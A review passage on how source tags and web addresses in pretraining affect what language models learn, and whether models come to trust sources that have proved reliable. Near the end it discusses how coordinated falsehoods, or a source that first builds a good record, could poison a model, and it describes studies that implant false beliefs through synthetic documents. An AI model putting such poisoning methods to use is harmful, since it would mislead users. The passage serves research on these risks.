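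The researchers then mixed biographies of the people whose details they meant to test, which they called useful data, with seven times as many tokens of junk, their term for biographies drawn from a population of 100 million. They trained the models eight times as long, so each person in the useful data still appeared 100 times. The models' capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of about 20, but only by a factor of 2 when the researchers put a special token at the start of every useful biography.

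More repetition also helped, but without the token, capacity was still 1.3 times lower than in the undiluted case after each useful person had appeared 1,000 times. With the token, 300 appearances were enough for capacity to match the undiluted case.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models can detect which web domains are rich in high-quality knowledge and learn from them first, and they suggest putting the domain name in front of every page. But the junk in their experiment differed from the useful data in how often each person appeared, not in how true it was. The same program wrote both sets of biographies with the same templates, and all of the people were fictional. Each person in the useful data appeared 100 times, while each person in the junk appeared about once, if at all. In another run, the junk described only 1,000 people, over and over, and did no harm.

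So the models had distinguished text whose facts recur from text whose facts don't, probably because memorising a biography lowers the training loss only if the same person comes up again. In the untagged mixture, most biographies are of people the model will rarely or never see again, and each update on one of them disturbs the weights that store the useful facts. The token marks the biographies that recur. Allen-Zhu and Li note that marking the junk instead works as well, so the token doesn't have to signal approval.

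The two sets of biographies had the same style, so style can't explain the result. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a tag can affect how much a model stores from a text, not just the style it writes in. On the web, though, repetition is an uncertain sign of accuracy. If text were judged by repetition, a site that repeats one health myth in a hundred articles would count as useful, while a local archive that records each fact once would count as junk.

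### The same idea on a real web crawl

Gao and colleagues tested the suggestion about domain names on real pages. They trained their main model, which has 1.6 billion parameters, on 160 billion tokens of DCLM, a filtered web crawl. Each page had its domain in front until the last 10% of training, called the cooldown. The cooldown continued the same run on fresh pages without domains, and the learning rate kept falling on its original schedule. The comparison model had the same design and was trained on the same number of tokens, but without tags.

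Both models took ten multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, with five solved examples before each question and no tag. The tagged model averaged 56.7% and the untagged model 55.7%. An untagged model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so tagging achieved the same score with a third less data. Selecting better pages instead of tagging them, by keeping the 70% of a larger pool that a quality classifier rated highest, gave 56.0%. The same classifier had already been used to filter DCLM, so Gao and colleagues don't claim that tags beat data selection in general.

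The average gain of one point is small, and most of it comes from two tests. OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science, rose by 5.2 points, and TruthfulQA rose by 3.3. Together they account for 8.5 of the net 10 points gained across all ten tests. MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects and is the broadest test of knowledge in the group, rose by 0.2. Three tests of common sense each fell by about a point or slightly more. The OpenBookQA gain may also reflect a low baseline, because the untagged model's score fell from 50.2% after 48 billion tokens to 46.0% by the end of training.

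Gao and colleagues could run each experiment only once. To estimate how much results vary by chance, they repeated the last 10% of the untagged model's training three times, each time on different data. The averages were 55.7%, 55.5% and 55.6%. This check leaves out any variation that arises in the first 90% of training, so the real spread is probably wider. The other experiments provide better evidence. They covered six combinations of four model sizes and three web corpora, and the tagged model had the higher average in all six, by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

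The rise on TruthfulQA, from 35.2% to 38.5%, might seem the most relevant to reliability, because the questions invite popular misconceptions. It is poor evidence. Untagged models reached 37.8% with more data, and also with selected data. At the three other model sizes, the tagged model did worse than the untagged one:

| Model size | TruthfulQA, untagged | TruthfulQA, tagged |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 39.2% | 37.9% |
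| 1.6 billion | 35.2% | 38.5% |
| 3 billion | 38.1% | 36.4% |
| 8 billion | 35.2% | 35.0% |

The untagged 1.6-billion-parameter model had scored 39.1% after 16 billion tokens, a tenth of its training, when it was much worse at nearly everything else. Its score on this test fell as it learned more, so the test can't show that tags taught another model which sources to trust.

The tagged model was also no better at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 13.3 on untagged pages, against 13.2 for the untagged model. This fits the theory that a tag reduces prediction error only while it is present. The untagged model trained on 240 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 12.9, yet it answered the test questions no better than the tagged one. The tagged model's better test scores must come from some effect of tagged training that perplexity doesn't measure.

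### When the address is a random string

Gao and colleagues then changed the tags to see which part of them mattered. Each row in this table is a 1.6-billion model trained on 160 billion tokens and tested without a tag:

| Tag in training | Average of ten tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| Domain (en.wikipedia.org) | 56.7% | 38.5% |
| Full address | 56.8% | 35.6% |
| A random string for each domain | 56.7% | 37.9% |
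| A topic written by a language model | 56.6% | 38.6% |
| Only the ending (org) | 56.2% | 38.1% |
| Domain if among the top 2%, otherwise "unknown" | 56.3% | 36.9% |
| Domain if among the top 0.2%, otherwise "unknown" | 56.4% | 35.3% |
| Domain, with no cooldown | 50.3% | 41.0% |

The researchers replaced each domain with a fixed random string, such as 7dsjuj3a-olp0, so that all pages from one site still shared a tag but the tag no longer contained any words. The model did just as well as it had with the real domain names, so the benefit did not come from the meaning of a name like "wikipedia" or "physicsforums".

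The random strings only rule out the possibility that the model trusts a page because it recognises a respectable name. The model may still have learned something about reliability, because it has to learn a site's record from its pages anyway, and it can do this as easily for 7dsjuj3a-olp0 as for Wikipedia.

The results with topic labels are harder to explain if the benefit comes from learning about sources. For this run, a language model read each page and described it in a few words, such as "technology leader biography". A careful site and a careless one could get the same label if they wrote about the same thing. If the benefit came from knowing each site's record, replacing sites with topics should have removed much of it, but the average fell by only a tenth of a point. However, the two kinds of label overlap, because the language model was also told to consider a page's genre and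 source, with "gaming forum" and "physics textbook" among the examples. A model trained on these labels could learn that physics textbooks are more accurate than gaming forums without knowing who published either.

Tags that carried less information helped less. Tagging pages only with an ending such as "org" or "com", which groups millions of pages together, gave about half the gain. Tagging only the most common domains also reduced the gain, even though the top 2% of domains account for 65% of the text. Tags on small sites may therefore contribute to the gain, although a site outside the top 2% has at most about a hundred pages in the corpus, which is little evidence from which to learn how reliable it is. But of the runs restricted to common domains, the one with more domains scored slightly lower than the one with fewer, so differences of a few tenths may be chance.

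The last row of the table shows why the cooldown is necessary. A model that saw tags throughout its training averaged only 50.3% when the questions had none. On CommonsenseQA it scored 37.2%, compared with 64.8% for the untagged model. It had probably learned the facts, because mixing in 10% of untagged pages throughout training raised the average to 56.4%, which suggests that untagged questions were unfamiliar input. Despite its low average, the model trained without those untagged pages has the best TruthfulQA score in the table, which is another reason not to read much into that test.

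### Do quality labels do better than addresses?

If a model benefits from knowing which text is good, a label that grades the text should help at least as much as its web address. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared the two in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages scored for educational value. The tag was the page's full address, its score, or one of 576 combinations of topic and format. They left one page in ten untagged throughout training, so the models needed no cooldown.

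Of the tags tested, only web addresses raised the model's average across nine tests, in which five solved examples preceded each question. The model trained with addresses averaged 47.8%, compared with 46.7% for the untagged model, and had already reached the untagged model's final average after 60 billion tokens. Training with quality scores gave 46.6%, and training with topics and formats gave 46.7%. Combining the address with the quality score gave 46.1%, lower than using no tag.

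This is only weak evidence against the idea that tags help by pointing out good text, because the quality tag in this experiment was coarse. FineWeb-Edu excludes low-scoring pages, so rounding the scores to whole numbers left only three possible tags: 3, 4 and 5. A tag with three values can't reduce the total loss on a page by more than ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, however long the page is. A web address can reduce it far more because there are so many possible addresses. The score also measures how educational a page looks, so the tag's failure is little evidence of what a label for accuracy would do.

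The gain from addresses also depended on the prompt including solved examples. It appeared with five examples before each question and nearly vanished with none (46.9% against 46.7%). Fan and colleagues connect this with Higuchi and colleagues' work on artificial grammars, where tagged training helped only when the prompt was long enough to reveal what kind of text it was. The solved examples don't contain the answer to the next question, so if tagged training had simply taught the model more facts, some of the gain should have remained without them. It seems more likely that the model became better at identifying the kind of text in the prompt and using the relevant knowledge. The evidence isn't conclusive, because examples also show a small model how to answer, which may be what lets it use the extra facts.

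The team also ran the recipe of Gao and colleagues, with a cooldown, and found no gain over the untagged model: 46.7% with examples and 46.2% without. The team used different data, model design and test software, and names these differences as possible reasons. The effect evidently does not survive every change of set-up.

### Finer labels, and labels with no content

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues tested quality scores again, this time keeping the first decimal. The finer scores sped up training. The model averaged 47.3% and, like the model tagged with web addresses, matched the untagged model's final score after 60 billion tokens. Finer topic labels, which a language model wrote in its own words, also gave 47.3%. The researchers concluded that a tag must make fine distinctions to speed up training, whatever those distinctions are about.

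They also tried putting the tag after the page instead of before it, and training the model to predict it:

| Tag | Average with tag before the page | Average with tag after the page |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | – |
| Empty brackets | 46.7% | – |
| Full address | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| Quality score, rounded | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Quality score, one decimal | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Topic and format, 576 labels | 46.7% | 46.7% |
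| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| Five meaningless tokens | 47.1% | – |

The researchers averaged three training runs for every setting that beat the untagged model. The untagged model's figures are the same as in the earlier study, so they appear to come from one run. A lead of 0.4 points over the untagged model is therefore weak evidence, while a full point is stronger.

A tag placed after a page trains the model to recognise the page's topic or quality from the text. A language model reads from left to right, so it can't use the tag when predicting the page. Some of these tags still improved test scores a little, so part of the benefit of tagging may come from learning to recognise kinds of text.

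The five meaningless tokens gave a stranger result. They were identical on every page and so carried no information, yet the model averaged 47.1%. To find out how the model used them, Fan and colleagues looked at its attention, meaning how strongly it drew on each earlier token as it read. They gave it synthetic documents of high, medium and low quality, and it drew on the five tokens in a different pattern for each group. The patterns did not separate as clearly by topic or format. The researchers suggest that the model had used the tokens to sort text by quality on its own. However, the two empty brackets produced no gain, and nobody has explained why five meaningless tokens should help when two do not.

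Combining good tags also gave no lasting benefit. A model that received both the address and the fine quality score learned faster at first, but ended level with a model trained without tags. If the model learned who was writing from the address and how good the page was from the score, the two together should have helped more than either alone. The two tags may carry much the same information. Alternatively, the model may form its own groups from the addresses, and a second label may divide the pages differently, a possibility Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi had raised when their combined tags did badly.

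Neither the domain nor the rest of the address accounted for the whole gain from the full address. The domain alone brought the average to 47.2%, and the rest alone brought it to 46.9%. Most of the model's attention went to the "https://" at the start, but training with only that part gave 46.6%, no better than no tag. The end of an address often summarises the page, as when a link to a news story contains its headline. Fan and colleagues think this is why training loss fell faster with addresses, since the model could copy words from them. The other useful tags improved test scores without making the loss fall faster.

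### Facts that depend on where the reader is

Some questions have several right answers. The school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia, and training data with news from both countries probably contains both facts. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether tags help a model distinguish such facts in *MAPLE*. They trained models on about 42 billion tokens of English-language news, with or without the address, country and continent in front of each article.

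Their test has 1,700 questions that don't name a country, such as which agency releases census numbers. The researchers asked each question for two countries with different answers. A model passed if it preferred the right country's answer both times. The experiment separates two things that are easy to confuse, because all the models in the main comparison received the country in the prompt, and only some had seen tags in training:

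| Model size | Passed, no tags in training | Passed, tags in training | Added by tagged training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.0% | 7.8% | 1.7 points |
| 3 billion | 21.4% | 24.1% | 2.8 points |

Most of the success came from naming the country in the prompt, which worked even on a model trained without tags. Tagged training added a little more. *MAPLE* also reports larger gains in accuracy, of 6.7 points for the smaller model and 9.2 for the larger. These gains compare a model with tags in both training and prompt to one with tags in neither, so they include the benefit of naming the country in the prompt. Each model was trained only once, and the researchers say repeated runs are needed to separate the effect from chance in pretraining.

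As in the other studies, most of the benefit of tagging came from the web address. A model trained with addresses alone predicted news text almost as well as one that also had the country and continent. This is unsurprising because about 43% of the addresses contained a country code, usually in an ending such as ".lk" for Sri Lanka. When the researchers left a continent out of the training data, the model predicted news from that continent less well, even with tags.

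These models had no cooldown, and they show the same dependence on tags that Gao and colleagues found. In one matched pair of billion-parameter models, the model trained with tags had a perplexity of 9.33 on tagged news, which was better than the model trained without tags scored on any text. On untagged news, the model trained with tags scored 10.45 and the other scored 9.97. Without a cooldown, adding tags improves predictions for tagged text but worsens them for untagged text.

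Mukherjee and colleagues' result shows that tags can help a model with facts as well as with wording. This can happen without any judgement about whether a source is good, because the model learns which facts go with which sources. They were not testing reliability, since the Australian and American answers are each true in their own country and the tag indicates which one applies.

### Favouring good sources or sorting text into groups

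Gao and colleagues offer two hypotheses for their results. The model may learn to prioritise useful sources, which in effect improves the mixture of text it learns from. Or it may use the tags to organise the corpus without learning which groups are better. They say they don't know how the mechanism works.

The joke and the biography about Tim Cook illustrate the second idea. A model trained without tags has to infer the source from the words, and while it is still bad at this, what it learns from the joke can interfere with what it learns from the biography. A tag distinguishes them from the first word, which could help the model learn from both, even if it treats the two as equally reliable.

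The best support for favouring comes from the invented biographies, where tagging an eighth of the text restored most of the lost capacity. But that experiment had one group worth memorising and another that was almost worthless, and the web isn't divided so clearly. On real pages, the evidence fits sorting better. Random strings and topics work as well as domains, rounded quality scores don't work, and labels that come too late to tell the model anything about a page can still help. *KoCo* (2026) also fits sorting better. It tags each document with "knowledge coordinates", meant to place it in a wider body of knowledge, and models with 1.6 billion parameters did better with these tags than with addresses or data selection.

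The two hypotheses are compatible, however, because a model has to separate a group of texts from the rest before it can favour that group. In the biographies, the token separated the groups, and the model came to favour one of them because memorising helped only there. The same could happen on the web with any tag fine enough to separate pages whose facts recur from pages whose facts don't, even if the tag were a random string or a topic.

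An experiment could distinguish between these two explanations. A researcher could train models with and without tags on text in which some facts appear only in strong sources and others only in weak ones, equally often and in similar wording, and then compare how well the models remember each kind. If tags make a model favour good sources, tagging should mainly improve memory for facts from the strong ones. If tags only sort text by source, memory for both kinds should improve by about the same amount. None of the studies of real web text described here made this comparison. They report average scores on general tests, which can't show which sources the model learned the answers from.

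Even if a model favoured claims that recur, it would not have learned reliability. It would often favour true claims, but it would also favour popular misconceptions.

Fan and colleagues came closest to answering this question from the models' internal states. They trained small classifiers on those states to predict a text's topic, its FineWeb-Edu score (a classifier's rating of how educational a page is), and which of 13 *Guardian* journalists wrote it. The classifiers did worst on all three with the untagged model. Training with addresses gave some of the best results for the FineWeb-Edu score and for identifying the journalist, which the researchers used as a measure of writing style. They did not test whether the states distinguished true statements from false ones, so the documented improvement is limited to how well a model represents topic, style and rated educational quality.

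## Does a model believe a source more after it has proved reliable?

In small artificial experiments, a model learns more from a source whose earlier statements agreed with the rest of its training data. The effect is modest, and statements that agree with the rest of the data can still be false. Nobody appears to have shown the effect in the pretraining of a real model.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. After ordinary training, a model takes in more from new text with one tag than from new text with another. They call this effect implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because no algorithm was designed to produce it.

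### Aliases for famous people

The researchers took 4,000 famous people, half of them women, and gave each a meaningless alias such as xyz. They wrote six questions about each person, on gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality, and used the alias instead of the name. A separate piece of training text, which they call a definition, linked the alias to the name. Each definition began with a tag, a random string of six characters.

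One tag was reliable. If it introduced xyz as Cleopatra, the training answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. Another tag was unreliable. If it introduced abc as Socrates, the training answers about abc were false of Socrates. The strings in this table are made up for illustration:

| Stage | Tag | Definition | Question and answer in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | kvrmqt xyz Cleopatra | What did xyz do? Queen |
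| 1 | Unreliable | wodzpe abc Socrates | What was the nationality of abc? United Kingdom |
| 2 | Reliable | kvrmqt bgn Darwin | None |
| 2 | Unreliable | wodzpe qwe Curie | None |

The team took Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, already pretrained on ordinary text, and trained it further (fine-tuning) in two stages. Stage 1 used definitions and questions for 1,000 people under each tag, with one of the six questions about each person held out as a test. Stage 2 used only definitions, for 320 new people under each tag. The team then asked all six questions about these new people and marked an answer correct if it was true of the person in the definition, regardless of the definition's tag.

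The training text in stage 2 contained no answers, so nothing in that stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. If the model still did better on questions about bgn than about qwe, stage 1 must have changed how it learned.

The model did better on people introduced with the reliable tag. The team repeated the experiment 20 times with new aliases, tags and division of the people, and found a difference they describe as small but significant. They also asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, a kind of question that was not in the fine-tuning data. The model gave fewer correct answers to these questions, but the gap between the tags was wider.

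During training, the model predicted the definitions almost equally well under both tags, so better memory for the reliable tag's definitions doesn't explain the gap. Under the unreliable tag, the model had learned that "Curie" follows "qwe", but it used this less when answering questions about qwe.

In stage 1, reliable definitions improved the model's answers to the held-back questions, compared with aliases that had no definition. Unreliable definitions made the answers slightly worse, so the model had absorbed some of the misleading information.

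This experiment includes a reward that the analysis of single documents left out. If a source correctly identifies xyz as Cleopatra, believing that source helps the model predict other documents that mention xyz. Next-word prediction can therefore reward a model for learning which source is reliable, even when both sources write in the same style.

### What strengthens or weakens the effect

In the main experiment, the reliable tag always marked correct definitions and the unreliable tag always marked wrong ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how often the reliable tag's definitions were right, and made the unreliable tag's definitions wrong equally often. At 50%, the tags carried no information and the model ignored them. How strongly it internalised a definition then depended only on whether the definition agreed with the training answers. As the tags became more accurate, the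 difference in how strongly the model internalised definitions with each tag grew.

At 95%, the model relied more on the tag than on the training answers. It was more likely to accept a definition that had the reliable tag but was contradicted by those answers than one that had the unreliable tag but was confirmed by them. This happened even though the model had five training answers about each alias from which to detect the mistake.

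Word order also mattered, and the effect was clear only when the person's name came last, after both the tag and the alias. This is partly because of the "reversal curse", a known weakness of language models. A model that has learned "A is B" often can't work out "B is A", so a definition that puts Cleopatra before xyz helps little with questions about xyz. When the alias came first and the tag last, the effect was weak on the ordinary questions and absent on the direct request for a name. A tag at the end can't influence the model's prediction of a name that comes before it.

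The effect grew with model size and became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. The researchers had expected this, since a model can detect that the answers about abc don't fit Socrates only if it has already learned something about him. They also found the effect in Llama-2-7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. On a harder set of questions about 6,900 films, books and other works, Pythia still showed the effect, but among the GPT-Neo models only the largest did.

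They also count T5-3B, which has a different architecture, among the replications, but the evidence in the appendix is weaker. T5-3B showed no effect in two-stage training on the films and books. In single-stage training, something like the effect appeared while the model's accuracy was falling, and the researchers say it isn't clear what was happening.

The effect did not require pretrained knowledge. The team trained a small model from scratch on aliases for the numbers from 0 to 99, with questions about whether an alias's number appeared in a list of eight. Over 50 runs, the effect was weak but statistically very clear. When the researchers added more training questions about each alias, the model could reach 99% accuracy on new questions, and the definitions no longer made a difference. On the web, a source's record might likewise matter mainly for facts that few other pages mention.

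The effect also appeared in an image task. A grid of nine handwritten digits served as the alias, a grid of nine labels as its identity, and a strip of black and white squares along the top as the tag. An image-recognition network learned more from new definitions with the reliable strip than from those with the unreliable one, as long as the training data contained at least 50 pairs of grids. The gap grew with more pairs.

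### What changes inside the model

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. One concerns gradients. The gradient of a text's training penalty shows how the penalty would respond to a small change in each of the model's parameters, and training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. Write g_d for the gradient of a definition's penalty and g_q for that of a related question. In the simplest kind of training, a small step of size η on the definition changes the penalty on the question by about

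−η · (g_d · g_q) = −η · |g_d| · |g_q| · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If the gradients point the same way, practice on the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can memorise the definition and get no better at the question.

The gradient-alignment hypothesis is that stage 1 training aligns the gradients of reliable definitions with those of their questions. The researchers measured the angles between these gradients after stage 1, using people from stage 2 whom the model had not yet been trained on. The gradients were better aligned under the reliable tag. They were also longer, which by the formula makes each step more effective. The distance between the gradients, another measure of alignment, showed either no difference or the opposite one, probably because the gradients were longer.

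But this is only a partial explanation, because under the formula, saying that a definition's gradient lines up with a question's is nearly the same as saying that learning the definition helps with the question. It is harder to explain why stage 1 would produce the alignment. The researchers point to earlier work on training in small random batches, which tends to favour parameter settings where the gradients of different batches agree. That tendency is stronger for smaller batches, so larger ones should weaken the effect.

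Larger batches did weaken the effect, and it vanished when the model processed nearly all the data in one batch. However, larger batches also lowered the model's accuracy on everything else, so something other than alignment may have been responsible. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the trend showed signs of reversing at the smallest batch size.

The other explanation, selective retrieval, is about how the model uses what it has stored. The model might store definitions with different tags in slightly different places and learn in stage 1 to retrieve from the place that holds the reliable ones when answering. It would store new definitions with the reliable tag there too, and so use them more. This would fit the finding that the model predicted both kinds of definition equally well.

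To test the idea, the team trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict which tag had introduced an alias in stage 1. The probes used activations from when the model was processing a question about that alias. When definitions followed the standard order of tag, alias and name, the probes did no better than chance. They also couldn't distinguish aliases that had been defined from those that hadn't. The model is therefore unlikely to retrieve a definition's source while processing the question and discount the definition if the source was unreliable, although a more complex classifier might have detected a trace of the tag.

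The probes did recover the tag when the alias came before it, although the model favoured the reliable source in both orders. The researchers think a narrower version of selective retrieval is plausible, in which the model retrieves only from where reliable definitions are stored and gets noise if no definition is there. But they can't explain why a probe would fail to detect that noise.

The mechanism matters if a trusted source later turns out to be wrong. A model that remembered where it learned each fact could in principle discount everything from that source. If the tag affects only how strongly the model learns a fact, and the model retains no information about the tag when it answers, it may be unable to do this.

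Perhaps the tags had come to mean "is" and "is not", so the model processed a definition as "qwe is not Curie" and did not treat qwe as Curie. The researchers tested this by using the words "is" and "is not" as tags and training a model on the second-stage definitions alone. The model did better with "is" than with "is not" when asked for the name behind an alias, but not when asked about attributes such as the country where the person had lived. Ordinary negation therefore reproduced only part of the effect. The researchers think this interpretation offers some insight into the result but does not fully explain it.

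### Trust in one source or distrust of another

Style can't explain the gap in these experiments, because the tags were random strings, the definitions had identical formats, and the team assigned people to tags at random. The only meaningful difference between the tags was how reliable they had been in stage 1. This is good evidence that a model can internalise more from text with a trusted tag.

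There is weaker evidence that the model came to trust the reliable tag. In stage 2 the researchers included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on aliases whose definitions carried the new tag than on those with the reliable one. On that test, the model hadn't learned to trust the reliable tag more than an unfamiliar one, though it trusted the unreliable tag even less. The researchers say they are unsure why. When they trained the model on all the data in a single stage, it did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

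The unreliable source was also unusual, because it was always wrong in the main experiment. Such a source is quite informative, since a reader who knows its record can rule out whatever it asserts. In the runs with imperfect tags, the two sources' accuracies still added up to 100%, with one right 95% of the time and the other 5%. Real sources are seldom so far apart. An encyclopaedia might be right 95% of the time and a forum 80%, and a model that distrusts a source that is always wrong might not distinguish between these two.

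The experiment also does not show how broadly a model's trust in a tag generalizes. The people in stage 2 were new, but the questions covered the same six attributes. The researchers found the effect in separate experiments on famous people and on films and books, but they did not test whether a model that had learned to trust a tag on people would also trust it on books.

### Invented newspapers

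Two other groups have found similar preferences with tags that look more like real sources. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, on text about 60 fictional chatbots. Two invented publications, TechNews and BusinessNews, disagreed about each chatbot's task. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included an unsourced description, which matched one of the two publications. The researchers then asked about the other 20, for which the model had seen only the two conflicting reports.

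| How often TechNews matched the unattributed descriptions | How often the model agreed with TechNews on new chatbots |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

These are averages over five runs. The last row is the control, in which neither publication was more reliable, and the model still leaned slightly towards TechNews. A record of 75% raised the model's agreement with TechNews to 92%. The model adopted the better source's version almost every time, rather than the three times in four that would have matched TechNews's record.

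The effect is much larger than in the alias experiment, but the task was easier because the model only had to repeat a description. Berglund and colleagues also tried to get the model to perform the task that the more reliable publication had described, but their early results were inconclusive. As with the aliases, the two sources' reliability rates added up to 100%.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) came closest to an independent replication in *Formality is Favored*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on biographies of 1,000 fictional people, in which two groups of invented newspapers gave conflicting details about the same person. For some people, the researchers added biographies that named no newspaper and agreed with one group or the other. For the rest, the model saw only one biography from each group, with nothing to settle the conflict.

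When the extra biographies were evenly split, the model showed almost no preference on these remaining people. When nine in ten agreed with one group, the model tended to give that group's version the higher probability. This preference grew gradually and levelled off after about ten passes through the data. It also appeared when all the biographies cited the same publication and only the issue number differed, with numbers below 1,000 for one group and above 1,000 for the other. The cue can thus be a property that several labels share, so the model doesn't have to learn each label's record separately.

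The position of the newspaper's name mattered here too. The model's internal representations of newspapers from the same group became similar when the name came at the start of a biography, but not when it came at the end.

### Style as a sign of reliability

Li and colleagues also examined preferences that a model already has when it leaves pretraining. They had Llama-2-7B learn conflicting biographies in different styles, with no newspaper names and no extra evidence about who was right. It then compared short statements based on each version. A score of 50% means no preference:

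| Styles in conflict | How often the model favoured the style named first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

The results behind these averages vary a lot. The preference for newspapers over novels was 80.1% for dates of birth but only 55.0% for employers. The model still favoured newspapers when the researchers wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, so it wasn't merely matching the style of the test. Among Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

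Formal text might be easier to learn from, whatever its reliability. A novel-style biography can surround a birth date with decorative language ("Once upon a time, specifically on October 22, 1803"), and the model did learn formal biographies faster. But its preference for newspaper-style biographies disappeared when Li and colleagues added evidence in which the newspaper and novel styles were equally likely to agree with the rest of the data. When nine in ten of the supporting biographies agreed with the novel-style ones, the model favoured the novel style.

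A model can learn that text in a certain style usually agrees with other text, and then use the style to decide how much to learn from a new document. This complicates the choice between reliability and style, since the model responds to style because style has predicted agreement with other text. Li and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates the preference for formal prose in this way. They haven't shown this for pretraining itself, because repeating it with altered data was too expensive.

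### Agreement is not truth

None of these experiments required the model to find out what is true. Li and colleagues' people and newspapers were fictional, so the "better" newspaper was the one that more of the other biographies supported. Berglund and colleagues' chatbots were also fictional. In the alias experiment, the reliable tag's definitions fitted real biographical facts, but the model learned to rely on them because they agreed with the training answers. The experiment with numbers worked the same way but used no facts about the world.

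Errors can also agree with each other. Krestnikov compared random errors with errors that follow a single false rule, and the difference also held in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters. These models gave the correct solution 54.5% to 56.8% of the probability against random errors, but only 49.3% to 50.7% against the false rule. Smaller models preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs once solutions from the false rule outnumbered correct ones by four to one.

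Krestnikov then altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing each name with another throughout, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal numbers of original and altered paragraphs preferred the originals in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs. These models were trained without tags, so they don't show how much a tag would help.

Tags could also lead a model to trust an unreliable source. Suppose that nine pages claim that magnets cure back pain for every page that denies it. A website that promotes magnets then agrees with the rest of the corpus 90% of the time, the same ratio that reversed the preference for newspapers over novels. A model that learned from this record might also believe the website more readily about vaccines. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could seem to confirm one another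 and so poison a model, by accident or by design. They add that widespread social biases could gain credibility in the same way. They think these risks may outweigh the benefits of teaching models which sources to trust.

Independent mistakes usually conflict, so anyone trying to exploit a model's trust would need to coordinate falsehoods, or build a good record on uncontroversial facts and then add a few false claims. None of the experiments with aliases or newspapers included a source that was reliable at first and became unreliable later.

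### How deeply a model believes something

Repeating a source's claim is weak evidence of belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, set out a stricter standard in a study of false facts that they had deliberately taught to language models. They judge the depth of a belief in three ways:

| Measure | What it asks | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Does the model use the fact in situations where nobody states it? | Set a task, or ask for a rough estimate, that depends on the fact |
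| Robustness | Does the belief survive scrutiny? | Challenge the model, or have another model argue against it |
| Internal representation | Does the model represent the fact as it represents things it knows to be true? | Apply a classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones |

Their main method was to fine-tune the model on tens of thousands of varied documents, written to take a false fact for granted. One such fact was that cakes bake best at 450°F, though the usual temperature is 350°F. A model that could reason at length before answering recalled that 350°F is common advice and still chose 450°F. On average over six implanted facts, letting the model reason longer made little difference. Models that had only been given a false fact in their prompt often gave it up in a debate.

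A model can believe a claim by one measure but not by another. One model that had learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, used the false law to solve physics problems. But it could identify the law as false when researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law.

The measure of internal representation needs similar care. Standard classifiers classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true. Slocum and colleagues then trained classifiers specifically to find the implanted falsehoods, and these caught all but the most plausible ones. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them, because the artificial documents had peculiarities, such as many words expressing surprise, and a classifier might pick up traces of these.

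By this standard, the experiments with tags have tested only shallow belief. Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model for a name or an attribute one step away from it. Berglund and colleagues asked for a description, and Li and colleagues compared the probabilities of simple sentences. None of the three groups challenged the model's answers or checked whether it represented the trusted source's claims as true.

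Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, applied the fuller set of tests to a model that had learned to treat the contents of a special "facts" field as true. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, with each document's fact in the field. They then put a new false fact in the field and counted how often the model acted on it without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the original model did this in 9% of responses, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The habit thus extended to facts that were not in the training documents. Under pressure, though, the model abandoned the new facts more readily than a model trained directly on documents about each one.

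The researchers also translated the model's intermediate activations into words and measured how strongly terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These terms were prominent when the original model processed a false fact, but not after the new training, which makes it less likely that the model was only acting as if it believed such facts. The researchers then rewarded the model for not mentioning the field. They caution that this made their measure less trustworthy, since a model may learn to hide the source of a claim without believing the claim more deeply.

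### From toy data to real pretraining

Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only toy datasets, and they call reproducing their results with real training data an important next step. No such experiment appears to have been published. It would need to test whether a model pretrained on web text learns more from new statements by sources that had been accurate before. Neither the studies of web addresses nor the experiment with invented biographies and junk tested this.

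Slocum and colleagues cite the alias experiment as their reason for running a related test. If ordinary pretraining teaches a model which institutions to trust, the model should believe a false fact more strongly when respected institutions vouch for it. The team had another model revise the documents that taught each false fact. One version attributed the claims to well-known, credible people and institutions, another to believable fictional ones, and a third removed every affiliation. The model trained on these documents believed the false facts to about the same degree in all three cases.

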